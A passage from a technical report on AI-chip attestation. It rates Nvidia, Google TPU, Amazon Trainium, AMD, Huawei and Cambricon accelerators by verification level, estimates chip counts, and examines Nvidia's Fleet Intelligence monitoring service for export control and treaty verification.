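|---|---|---|
| All makers | 42 | Total for September 2025, multiplied by 2.6 |
| Google TPU | 7.8 | 3.8 at the end of 2025, about 1 in the first quarter and 3 in the next two |
| Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon | 4.9 | 3.1 at the end of 2025, then sales at the pace of the previous quarter |
| Nvidia Hopper and A100 | 5.0 | Few sales in 2026 |
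| Remainder, nearly all Blackwell | 24.3 | |

The remainder equals about 9.6 million Blackwell chips, nearly three times as many as at the end of 2025. This estimate could be wrong by several million H100-equivalents. If Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers sold twice as much in each quarter of 2026 as the table assumes, the Blackwell total would fall to about 22.6 million H100-equivalents.

At the same 85% rack share, about 3.4 million of the 24.3 million H100-equivalents could reach level 4. The other roughly 21 million could sign reports but could not keep the work secret from whoever controls the host software. Those 21 million slightly exceed Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI computing power sold by the world's chip makers by the end of 2025. If Confidential Bare Metal counts as level 4, nearly all of the 24.3 million could qualify, although cloud companies have only recently begun to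 offer it and owners would still have to turn it on.

Rubin barely affects these totals yet, since its sales began only after July 2026. NVIDIA has reported that production is increasing and that racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but has not given a number. Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had made the racks available to its customers by October 1.

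Google's plans suggest this could change quickly. ServerNews reports that Google Cloud expected to make Vera Rubin machines generally available in Europe in November and intends to expand to as many as 960,000 Rubin chips across its sites, enough to fill about 13,300 racks. If 85% of the Blackwells sold through October 2025 went into Grace racks, only about 380,000 were standalone chips that could reach level 4. Google's planned total would be about two and a half times that number, and each Rubin chip is faster than a Blackwell. Google has not said when it expects to have them all.

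## Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips made up about a quarter of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Most customers rent these chips through the cloud and never handle them, so the two companies have had less reason than Nvidia to let outsiders check individual chips.

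Both companies attest their servers with a security chip that holds a key and signs reports about the machine. As with the A100, these reports can stay valid after someone replaces the accelerators. For each generation, it therefore matters whether the accelerator has its own identity key or only the server does.

### Google's security chips

Google protects its servers with a security chip called Titan. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that Titan sits between the components that load the start-up firmware, including the main processor, and the memory that holds it. Titan gives the machine a cryptographic identity. By default, Google's production machines start only software with a valid signature.

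The same document describes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into the chip. Caliptra gives the chip a unique identity, measures its firmware and signs the measurements with a key that the hardware protects. A TPU with Caliptra and a certificate from Google would reach at least level 2. In September 2024, Google Cloud listed TPUs among the types of chips that Caliptra serves, but did not name any TPU generation.

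According to Google Cloud, building the root of trust into the chip it protects makes one physical attack much harder. When the security chip is separate, someone with physical access can tamper with the wiring between the two, which could let altered firmware load undetected.

### How Private AI Compute attests its servers

Google's most detailed account of TPU attestation concerns Private AI Compute, a service that processes private data from phones on Google's servers. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company extended its Titanium security architecture, which includes Titan and Caliptra, to TPU hardware starting with the sixth generation, the TPU v6e (also called Trillium). The service's TPU servers run only attested software, and nobody can log in to them to run commands.

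Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how a phone's request reaches a TPU:

1. The phone encrypts its data using a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. A front-end server receives the request. It runs in a protected environment on an ordinary processor, which signs a report of the server's software.
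3. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, checks this report and issues a token that soon expires.
4. Keystore decrypts data only for a server that presents a valid token.
5. The front-end server passes the request through other servers to a TPU server. These servers also authenticate one another with credentials that Google issues only after checking their attestation.

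The phone can confirm that some server was able to use the key in Keystore. It receives no report signed by a TPU, so it relies on Google to have checked everything behind that server. Google calls this attestation "internal-facing".

The TPU servers prove their identity to Google with factory-installed keys that are "bound to Titan". This probably means that the keys belong to a Titan chip beside the TPU, in which case someone could replace the TPU without changing the key. But the TPU might also contain its own key, endorsed by Titan. A v6e server therefore almost certainly has an identity key, but Google's description does not show whether the v6e chip itself has one.

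### What NCC Group reviewed

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025. They covered the TPU platform only in the first phase, a 21-person-day review of the whole system's architecture. Later phases examined the code and settings of other components, and the AMD-based CPU platform was out of scope. None of the 11 findings in the public report concerns TPU hardware, but this is weak evidence that the hardware is sound, because the consultants considered only its place in the overall design.

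The consultants also depended on Google for some of their evidence. They wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not save users' data to a file, but they did not have permission to inspect the live system, so Google's staff deliberately crashed three programs while the consultants watched on a shared screen.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the service protects users well against rogue employees but not against Google itself. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copied users' data. The reviewers consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever designs an AI chip could build a hidden channel into it. In theory, the chip could process data without decrypting it, but the known methods are far too slow for modern AI models.

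Level 4 requires that the operator be unable to read the work. Google operates these servers, so Private AI Compute does not meet that level, even though its protections against individual employees resemble those of confidential computing.

### The TPU 8tx

Google announced its first TPU system for confidential computing on November 9, 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8tx combines Google's TPU 8t chip with AMD processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's protections for virtual machines extend to the TPUs. The system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory.

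This is the clearest public sign that a TPU has its own identity, since the system needs something to check for each accelerator. The 8tx is a new arrangement of existing silicon, so the ordinary TPU 8t presumably has the same ability. But TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished. It is not clear where the identity key is stored or who certifies it.

Customers cannot use the 8tx yet, as Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". Google's documentation also states that TPUs cannot currently attach to its confidential virtual machines, so a customer who rents a v6e or v7 cannot repeat CENSUS's test on Google Cloud, in which the customer attested both the main processor and the H100.

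Apple has apparently chosen chips other than TPUs for its private AI service, Private Cloud Compute. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was hosting an expansion of the service, and named Intel and Nvidia as partners, with Titan as the hardware root of trust. TPUs may not yet have met Apple's transparency requirements, although Apple could have had other reasons.

### Amazon's Nitro System

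Amazon builds its cloud servers around the Nitro System, which has dedicated cards that handle networking and storage, a security chip that prevents the main processor from changing the server's firmware, and a small hypervisor that divides each server among virtual machines. Amazon says its employees cannot log in to these servers. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The review covered employees' access to customer data, not the identity of accelerators.

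Customers can request two kinds of signed reports from these servers. One covers a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine inside the machine the customer rents. The hypervisor hashes the enclave's software and signs the hashes together with the customer's nonce, and the certificates lead back to Amazon. Enclaves cannot use accelerators, so these reports do not cover work on Trainium.

In 2025, Amazon extended attestation to whole rented machines, including those with AI chips. A customer can now check that a Trainium machine started an approved software image. But Nitro signs the attestation report here too, and the measurements in it describe the machine's software, not the individual Trainium chips.

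Trainium2 may have some security hardware. Amazon announced in April 2024 that it planned to extend Nitro's encrypted handling of data to the chip, which would support secure communication with other devices. The chip would need to hold encryption keys for this, but it could create new ones for each session, and temporary keys would not identify it. It is not publicly known whether Trainium2 or Trainium3 has a permanent key with a certificate.

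### Levels by generation

The table places each chip at the level that public evidence best supports. A Level 1 rating depends on the assumption that Google and Amazon check the accelerators' firmware before loading it, as they do with the servers' firmware.

| Chips | What the company states | What outsiders have checked | Main unknown | Level of the chip | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
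| TPU v4, v5e and v5p | Titan identifies Google's servers | Nothing specific to these chips | Whether the chip has any key | 1 | Medium |
| TPU v6e and v7 | Titanium security covers TPU hardware; factory keys are tied to Titan | The architecture of Private AI Compute | Whether the key is in the TPU | 1, possibly 2 | Low |
| TPU 8t | The 8tx uses the same silicon | No published review | Where the key is and who certifies it | 2 | Medium |
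| TPU 8i | Titanium security covers TPU hardware | No published review | Whether it shares the 8t's features | 1, possibly 2 | Low |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential computing with AMD processors | Google's own experts have reviewed AMD's security firmware | How the TPU proves its identity | 4, once available | Medium |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | Nitro protects the server | The design of Nitro | Whether the chip has any key | 1 | Medium |
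| Trainium2 and Trainium3 | Nitro attests the rented machine; encryption planned for Trainium2 | The design of Nitro | Whether the chip has a permanent key | 1, possibly 2 | Low |

A verifier who accepted the server's key in place of the chip's could rate most of these chips higher. Google already attests v6e servers while they are running, so v6e would reach level 3 if Google let outsiders request the reports. The verifier would still need another way to know which TPUs were in the server.

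### One company as designer, operator and certificate issuer

When Microsoft runs H100s, Nvidia issues the certificates. To fake a report, Microsoft would have to extract a key, find a flaw in the chip or persuade Nvidia to help. Google would face none of these obstacles with a TPU in its own data center.

Suppose Google agreed to show a foreign government that 10,000 TPUs were in a particular building and running approved firmware. To cheat, Google could certify 10,000 extra keys, store them on an ordinary server and use them to answer every request. The signatures and certificates would be valid, so the government could not detect the fraud from the reports. Google could also move the real TPUs elsewhere or run different firmware on them.

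A report from a TPU in Google's own data center is worth about as much as a signed statement from Google. It still has some value because Google's internal controls are designed to stop any one employee from producing a false report. A deception would therefore require several teams to cooperate, and anyone involved might reveal it. Google would also risk legal penalties for lying to a regulator.

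How much this matters depends on who is checking. The US government can subpoena Google and Amazon, send inspectors and question employees under oath. A rival government checking compliance with a treaty would need permission to do those things, and it would have more reason to suspect that the companies were working with the US government.

The problem is smaller when a company other than Google runs the TPUs. Google now lets some customers put TPUs in their own data centers, and Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. If those TPUs have their own keys, Google can check them much as Nvidia can check an H100 that Microsoft operates. The chip's own key also matters more in these cases, because a customer could remove TPUs from a server and the server's Titan identity would still be valid.

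### Whether audits and public logs could help

Google addresses the lack of independence by letting outsiders inspect more of the system. Before a Private AI Compute server program handles any requests, Google publishes the program's hash in a public ledger designed to reveal later changes. Researchers who also had the servers' signed reports could compare them with the ledger, and a hash found only in a report would show that Google was running an undisclosed program.

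In November 2025, outsiders could see only the ledger. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google, and auditors it gave internal access, could verify whether parts of the service had been compromised. Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve programs were genuine. The reviewers were also unsure whether the log covered all the configuration files that could affect security.

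Even with these gaps closed, the ledger would list programs, not chips. Checking the hardware would require a similar public list of every TPU's identity key. Broadcom supplies the finished chips to Google, so an auditor could compare its shipment records with the number of keys on the list. This comparison would expose a large batch of keys for nonexistent chips. It would not reveal whether Google had kept copies of real chips' keys, so the auditor would also need to confirm at the factory that each chip generated its key internally and never released it.

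Another option is to give part of the job to a different company. Private AI Compute already does this to hide users' internet addresses. Requests pass through servers run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which can't see the content and which hide the user's address from the Google inference servers that process it. Google would normally need help from one of those companies to link an address to the content of a request, although the reviewers found that the timing of requests could sometimes reveal a user.

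The 8tx may provide a similar division, because Google cannot forge AMD's signature on a report about the main processor. The benefit would be limited if Google alone certified the TPUs. A separate verifier has the same limitation. ASCII's *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports that Intel's attestation service can now independently check Confidential Space, one of Google's protected environments. This guards against Google misreporting a check's result, but Intel could not identify a false TPU with a genuine Google certificate.

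Physical inspection may be more practical for these chips than for Nvidia's, which are spread among many owners. By Epoch AI's estimates, the data centers in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for Anthropic held over 70% of all Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Inspectors could count most of these chips by visiting two sites, even if no chip could sign a report.

### TPU counts by generation

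Epoch AI's January 2026 table covers TPUs from late 2022 to November 2, 2025:

| Generation | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of TPU computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1% |
| v5e | 2.36 | 0.47 | 15% |
| v5p | 0.66 | 0.31 | 10% |
| v6e | 2.26 | 2.10 | 68% |
| v7 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 6% |

The v5e is slightly more common than the v6e, but all v5e chips combined have less than a quarter of the v6e's total computing power. These shares are less certain than the overall total, and Epoch AI warns that the real mix could differ substantially.

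The v7, also called Ironwood, was only beginning to ship when the table ended. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives its speed as 4.6 petaflops, or 4.6 / 1.98 ≈ 2.3 H100s. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100s each. A v6e equals only about 0.93 H100s, so nearly all of these TPUs must have been v7s or newer. The average is slightly above the v7's rating, perhaps because of rounding or because Broadcom had begun shipping eighth-generation chips. Production usually starts before Google makes a new model generally available.

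By September 2026, all the TPUs ever shipped came to about 7.8 million H100-equivalents. There is no public breakdown by model, but the table allows a rough estimate:

- **Older than v6e:** 0.8 million, or about 10%. Broadcom had stopped making these models by the end of 2025.
- **v7 and newer:** 3.5 million to 4.9 million, or 45% to 63%. The higher figure assumes that Broadcom made no v6e chips after November 2, 2025. The lower one assumes that v6e chips supplied half the computing power it shipped from then until June 2026.
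- **v6e:** the remaining 2.1 million to 3.4 million.

So about 90% of TPU computing power is in generations whose hardware is covered by Titanium security, according to Google. Most TPUs meet level 2 if the v6e and v7 have their own certified keys, but hardly any do if only Titan has a key.

### Trainium counts and sales to outside customers

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provide about 0.94 million H100-equivalents. The older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips add between 0.04 million and 0.19 million, depending on which estimate of their number is correct.

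Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Amazon said in February 2026 that customers were using it for production work, but did not say how many chips it had installed. Amazon rates each Trainium3 at 2.52 petaflops for 8-bit numbers, or about 1.3 H100s. The 180,000 chips that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2025 would equal about 230,000 H100s.

If Amazon kept adding 221,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, its pace at the end of 2025, it would have added roughly 660,000 by September 2026. That is about 520,000 chips if all of them were Trainium3s. The true number could be much higher, since other makers' sales grew quickly over the same period.

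The number of TPUs outside Google's data centers is also unknown. Vahdat reports that the TPU business has nearly 100 customers, but most may rent the chips from Google. Epoch AI still attributed every TPU to Google in its April 2026 ownership estimates.

Anthropic's plans could greatly increase outside use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's TPU deal will expand to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. A v7 uses up to 960 watts. If two-thirds of the power went to v7s and the rest to cooling and other equipment, 3.5 gigawatts would run about 2.4 million chips, with the computing power of 5.7 million H100s. That is nearly three-quarters of the computing power of all the TPUs shipped by September 2026. It is unclear how many of Anthropic's TPUs will be in data centers that Google does not run.

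## AMD, Huawei and Cambricon chips

AMD, Huawei and Cambricon account for about 10% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. AMD, like Nvidia, sells its GPUs to companies that run data centers, so the operator is usually not the company that issues the certificates. AMD describes attestation for its newest Instinct GPUs, but most of the Instinct GPUs it had sold by the end of 2025 are older models, whose data sheets and firmware notes do not describe signed reports. Even a working identity key in a chip from Huawei or Cambricon, the two Chinese makers in Epoch AI's database, is of little use to a verifier who does not trust the company that certified it.

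### Attestation on AMD's processors

AMD's confidential computing is best documented for its EPYC server processors. AMD's attestation guide covers the third EPYC generation and later. Each processor has a key for signing reports, and an AMD online service provides the matching certificates. The IETF wiki describes a chain of three: a certificate for the individual processor, one for its product family, and AMD's root certificate. The processor's certificate applies to only one set of firmware versions, so the verifier needs a new one after a firmware update. The verifier can also refuse certificates for versions with known flaws.

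These reports do not cover the GPUs, so they have the same gap as reports from the security chip in an A100 server.

A GPU can join a confidential virtual machine only if both the processor and the GPU support it. AMD calls the processor's part SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO). According to AMD's white paper, the virtual machine uses SEV-TIO to retrieve a device's identity and configuration before trusting it. The device must also prevent the host's software from accessing the virtual machine's work. A GPU without an identity key would fail the identity check even if the processor supported SEV-TIO.

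### The MI300 family

The MI300X was AMD's main AI chip from December 2023, and the MI325X is a version with more memory. AMD's 2024 data sheet for the MI325X covers speed, memory and virtualization, but not secure boot, device identity or attestation. The omission is weak evidence that the chip lacks these features, since Nvidia's product brief for the A100 also left out the factory key that Microsoft later described.

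The firmware notes suggest that the chips have some security hardware. AMD (2026) and AMD (2025) list a component called "ROT", presumably a root of trust, in the firmware packages for the MI300X and MI325X respectively, but neither explains what it does. The name would fit a part that only checks signatures at start-up, which would put the chips at level 1. The packages also update the board that holds the GPUs, so the root of trust may be on the board, as it is in A100 servers.

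The MI300A combines processor cores and a GPU in one package. If the processor half had a certified key like an EPYC's, that key could not be separated from the GPU, but AMD's attestation guide names only EPYC processors. About 44,500 of the roughly 114,000 MI300As sold are in El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, so an inspector could find many of them without a key.

### The MI350 series

AMD launched the MI350X and MI355X in June 2025. AMD's data sheet lists secure boot, protected updates and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which AMD says verifies that a GPU is authentic.

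DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is an industry standard for deriving keys from both a secret in the chip and a hash of the firmware. The A100's boot code may lack this step.

It is unclear where the MI350 stores its secret key. "Platform-level" could refer to the board, which holds eight GPUs. The firmware notes for the series (AMD, 2026) again list a "ROT" component in a package that also updates the board. If the key belongs to the board, someone could replace a GPU without changing the key. But AMD describes the feature as a check on the GPU's authenticity, which suggests that each GPU has its own key.

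The MI350 series probably reaches level 3, because its data sheet does not limit attestation to a special mode. Blackwell's rating is more certain, because Nvidia already runs a service that collects signed reports from working chips.

The data sheet lists a way to divide one GPU among ordinary virtual machines, which protects customers from one another but not from the operator. It does not mention confidential virtual machines. AMD advertises "Confidential AI" for a related model, the MI350P, when used with EPYC 9005 processors. This could mean that the protected environment includes the GPU, or only that the processor protects its own part of the work.

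### The MI455X and the Helios rack

The MI455X is the first Instinct GPU in this group for which AMD describes all the parts of level 4. AMD gives its launch date as July 23, 2026. AMD's white paper lists a root of trust in the GPU's own silicon, support for SPDM, and a protected environment with trusted I/O. The hardware can also encrypt traffic between GPUs, but this is optional, so a verifier would need evidence that the operator had turned it on.

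The MI455X goes into a rack called Helios, which holds 72 GPUs and 18 EPYC processors. AMD says a virtual machine on this system does not have to trust the host's operating system. Unlike Nvidia's Grace racks, Helios would therefore meet even the stricter version of level 4, which protects the work from whoever controls the host software.

AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* also advertises "continuous attestation at every layer". Repeated measurements could show changes since a chip last started, which an ordinary report may miss. AMD does not say there what Helios measures or how often. These are AMD's own descriptions of a new product, not the results of a test like the one CENSUS ran on the H100.

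AMD rates each MI455X at 20.13 petaflops for 8-bit numbers, about 10.2 times the H100's 1.98 petaflops. A full rack has the computing power of about 730 H100s, and roughly 1,400 racks would match all the Instinct chips AMD sold from January 2024 to September 2025.

Sources disagree about when these racks will arrive in large numbers. AMD expected volume deployments in the second half of 2026, and ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that Helios was going into production at the launch. The Next Web put mass production in the second quarter of 2027, with only engineering samples before then. Its article gives a lower memory speed than AMD's white paper does, so it may reflect an earlier plan.

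### Instinct sales by model

| GPU | H100-equivalents sold, January 2024 to September 2025 | Attestation that AMD describes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 9,000 | Not assessed | Not rated |
| MI300X, MI300A and MI325X | 881,000 | A "ROT" component in MI300X and MI325X firmware, function not stated | 1, possibly higher (low confidence) |
| MI350X and MI355X | 126,000 | DICE identity and attestation | Probably 3 |
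| MI350P | Not listed | The same, plus "Confidential AI" with EPYC | Probably 3, possibly 4 |
| MI455X | None | SPDM, trusted I/O and encrypted links | 4, according to AMD |

The MI300 family provides 87% of the computing power in this table, so AMD's capable share depends mainly on what the family's "ROT" component can sign. A single AMD document on that component could change whether almost 0.9 million H100-equivalents count as capable.

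The MI350 series' share of AMD's total computing power is growing quickly. That total rose from 1.02 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 to 1.24 million by December. The MI350 series made up 57% of the computing power AMD sold in the third quarter. If it made up between 57% and 100% of fourth-quarter sales, its share of AMD's total was 21% to 28% at the end of the year. If AMD then kept selling at the same pace and sold nothing older than the MI350, the MI350 and any newer chips would have made up about half of the total by September 2026.

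### Chips from Microsoft, Meta and Intel

This report does not rate Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA or Intel's Gaudi chips because the available figures cover their sales, not their security. Microsoft and Meta run their own chips, so their certificates would have the same weakness as Google's. Intel sells its Gaudi chips to others but, according to Epoch AI, missed a $500 million sales target for them in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in 2025. Even if Intel had sold the 250,000 Gaudi3 chips it hoped to sell that year, they would have made up only about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

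### Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan 590

Huawei's Ascend chips had a total computing power equivalent to about 710,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or 3.5% of the world total. According to Epoch AI's table, the newer 910C provided 71% of this and the 910B the rest.

This total is uncertain partly because analysts disagree about how many of each chip Huawei sold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000 H100-equivalents for the year instead of 530,000.

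The conversion to H100s is also uncertain. Epoch AI could not find a published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumes twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster with 8-bit numbers, Huawei's total would fall to about 0.46 million.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026, from about 300,000 chips to about 600,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei already sold about 600,000 in 2025, so the plan implies growth only if Bloomberg's lower starting figure is right.

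Cambricon's count has a firmer basis. Its annual report gives production of 127,673 chips in 2025, an increase of 409.84%, which implies about 25,000 in 2024:

127,673 / (1 + 4.0984) ≈ 25,042

Epoch AI takes this figure as the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, sold in 2024. For 2025, it starts from total sales of 117,436 chips and subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, leaving about 110,000. The total for both years is roughly 135,000 chips, each equal to about 0.26 H100s.

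Bloomberg reported that Cambricon had a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. If all 300,000 were 590s, they would add about 78,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI did not expect large-scale production of the newer 690 until the second half of the year.

Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips are left unrated here, rather than counted as unable to attest, because it is unclear whether they can. Huawei researchers have proposed a confidential-computing design for Ascend, called Ascend-CC, but the proposal does not show what the 910B and 910C on sale contain. The figures for the Siyuan 590 cover its sales and speed, not its boot process or keys.

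### Whose certificates a verifier accepts

Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs, and an American inspector wants to check 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in a Chinese data center. Even if every chip returned a valid report, Huawei would have issued the certificates, and it could certify fake chips as easily as Google could. The US government can subpoena Google, but not Huawei in China. The same applies to Cambricon, whose chips are also made in China, by the manufacturer SMIC.

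The inspector would also need Huawei's reference values to check the firmware measurements, and Huawei might not share them with a foreign government. Without them, the inspector could record each chip's firmware hash on the first visit and watch for changes, but could not tell a routine update from tampering.

This matters for an agreement that covers China's own chips as well as American ones. It does not hinder US export enforcement, which concerns where American chips go.

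China has the same problem with Nvidia's chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. In its notice, the regulator mentioned calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches.

Attestation cannot settle that dispute. A valid report from an H20 shows that the chip started with firmware Nvidia approved, but the regulator suspects Nvidia itself. A certified key might even add to the suspicion, because the location checks that CNAS proposes depend on one. Beijing would probably object to AMD's certificates for the same reason.

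A verifier could reduce its dependence on the maker by issuing its own certificates. Draft guidance from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, separates establishing trust in a device's key from issuing a certificate for it. Version 1.3 of SPDM lets a device produce a certificate signing request, which contains a public key and asks for a certificate. If a chip supported this, an inspector could collect the request and certify the key under a root that the inspector's own government controls.

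The draft notes as a drawback that only the key being certified signs the request. The inspector would therefore have to connect to each chip directly, as with a key added to an A100 by an update. The new certificate would also not show whether the maker had kept a copy of the key, and the two governments would still have to agree on which firmware to accept.

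## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service

The ratings so far describe what each chip can sign, but not how many chips anyone checks. The best evidence on that comes from Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia service that requests signed reports from working chips in customers' data centers. Nvidia announced it as an optional monitoring tool in December 2025 and now plans to require it for some customers, but it covers only about 1% of the chips Nvidia has sold.

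### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The software would estimate the country from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Star, 2025). Members of Congress from both parties had called for measures against smuggling, and the Justice Department had charged smuggling rings that allegedly tried to bring more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

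In its announcement, Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool that would help data centers track power use, overheating and errors. It said that customers would choose whether to install the software and that the software could not change a chip's settings. Nvidia also repeated its denial of kill switches and backdoors.

The early-access version was apparently called GPU Health, which Nvidia describes in nearly the same terms as Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The service is free for anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-center chips.

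Participation then became less voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

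Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of chip models and no consequence for companies that refuse. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, which would give Nvidia more influence over companies that want new chips than over those that already have enough. The requirement does not apply to US companies or to foreign companies that buy chips only for their own use. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects Nvidia's wider compliance program to matter particularly to its partners in Malaysia and Singapore, where new US rules on remote access to chips also apply.

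### How the service checks a chip

The owner installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. It collects operating data, such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to Nvidia. The agent's code is open source, so owners can see what it collects. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent should need less than 500 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor's time.

To enroll a server, the owner gives the agent an access token from Nvidia. The agent exchanges this for longer-term credentials and stores them with the addresses it will use to send data and obtain nonces. On chips that support attestation, a check then works as follows:

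1. The agent obtains a nonce and uses Nvidia's attestation software to request a report from the GPU.
2. The GPU signs its measurements with its own key, much as an H100 does in confidential mode.
3. The agent sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service for checking.
4. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the owner sees the result on a dashboard.

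NVIDIA says these checks run daily or on demand. If someone unplugged a B200 and shipped it abroad, it would miss its next daily check.

The owner can also stop the checks with one command, which deletes the agent's credentials. The server then sends nothing until the owner enrolls it again. An auditor could still notice the gap. Owners can have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time, but its inventory reports continue to list them.

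An auditor would probably receive these reports. Nvidia can sign one so that a third party can check it with open-source software. NVIDIA's *Reports* explains that a valid signature proves Nvidia's service produced the file and nobody has altered it since. That is weaker evidence than a signature from each chip. An inventory might list a B200 that passed attestation next to an A100 that the server merely reported, and Nvidia's signature would cover both equally. The auditor therefore has to check each chip's integrity status.

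An owner could fake unsigned entries as easily as the A100 serial numbers discussed earlier, and could also imitate the agent's temperature readings because its code is public. Serial numbers can be wrong even when the owner reports them honestly. Nvidia once fixed an error that gave duplicate numbers for GB200 GPUs.

Location is harder to establish than identity. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", but the owner can set the zone's name when enrolling a server, so the name is not independent evidence of the server's location.

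### Which chips the service supports

As of September 2026, the newest version in the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* was 1.9. Nvidia's documents together give this support list:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | Not listed | No |
| Ampere | A100 | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Since version 1.4 | No |
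| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes, with confidential-computing mode off |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Yes, with confidential-computing mode off |

According to the release notes for version 1.4, the service "now supports" Ampere and Ada Lovelace data-center GPUs, including both memory sizes of the A100, which it had previously "rejected as unqualified". The notes do not mention attestation, which NVIDIA's installation guide limits to "Blackwell and newer GPUs", so the older chips gained only monitoring.

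The installation guide does not name Grace racks, but the error in the release notes about duplicate serial numbers on GB200s shows that customers use the service on Grace machines. It does not prove that attestation works there.

Fleet Intelligence does not attest chips in confidential-computing mode, even Blackwell chips. Users of these chips can instead request reports with Nvidia's separate attestation tools. A count of the chips that pass Fleet Intelligence's checks would therefore miss some chips that attest regularly.

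### Why Hopper is excluded

Nvidia has not publicly explained why Fleet Intelligence attests Blackwell chips but not Hopper chips. The closest thing to an explanation is an unnamed Nvidia official's statement, in the December 2025 Reuters report, that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere. Those features could be in the silicon, the firmware or both. The official also said that Nvidia was examining options for the older generations.

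Hopper chips already have the key and the measured boot process. Software for requesting a report also exists. The Fleet Intelligence agent uses Nvidia's attestation tools, and Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* includes instructions for single- and multi-GPU Hopper servers. Hopper lacks only a documented way to get a report with confidential-computing mode off.

One entry in the release notes may reflect a hardware difference. Version 1.7 added an error message for when a protocol called DOE is unavailable during attestation. Nvidia expands DOE as "Device Owner Enablement", but in the PCIe standard it stands for Data Object Exchange, a mailbox through which a computer can exchange SPDM messages with a device. If Fleet Intelligence uses that mailbox and Hopper chips lack it, the agent would need another route to the chip. The driver already provides one in confidential mode, and new firmware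 might be able to open it in ordinary operation. This is speculative, because Nvidia may mean something else by DOE.

It could also be a product decision. Nvidia would have to write and test new firmware for a generation it has largely stopped selling, and owners would have to install it. Nvidia did add monitoring for the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, but that required no new ability in the chips themselves.

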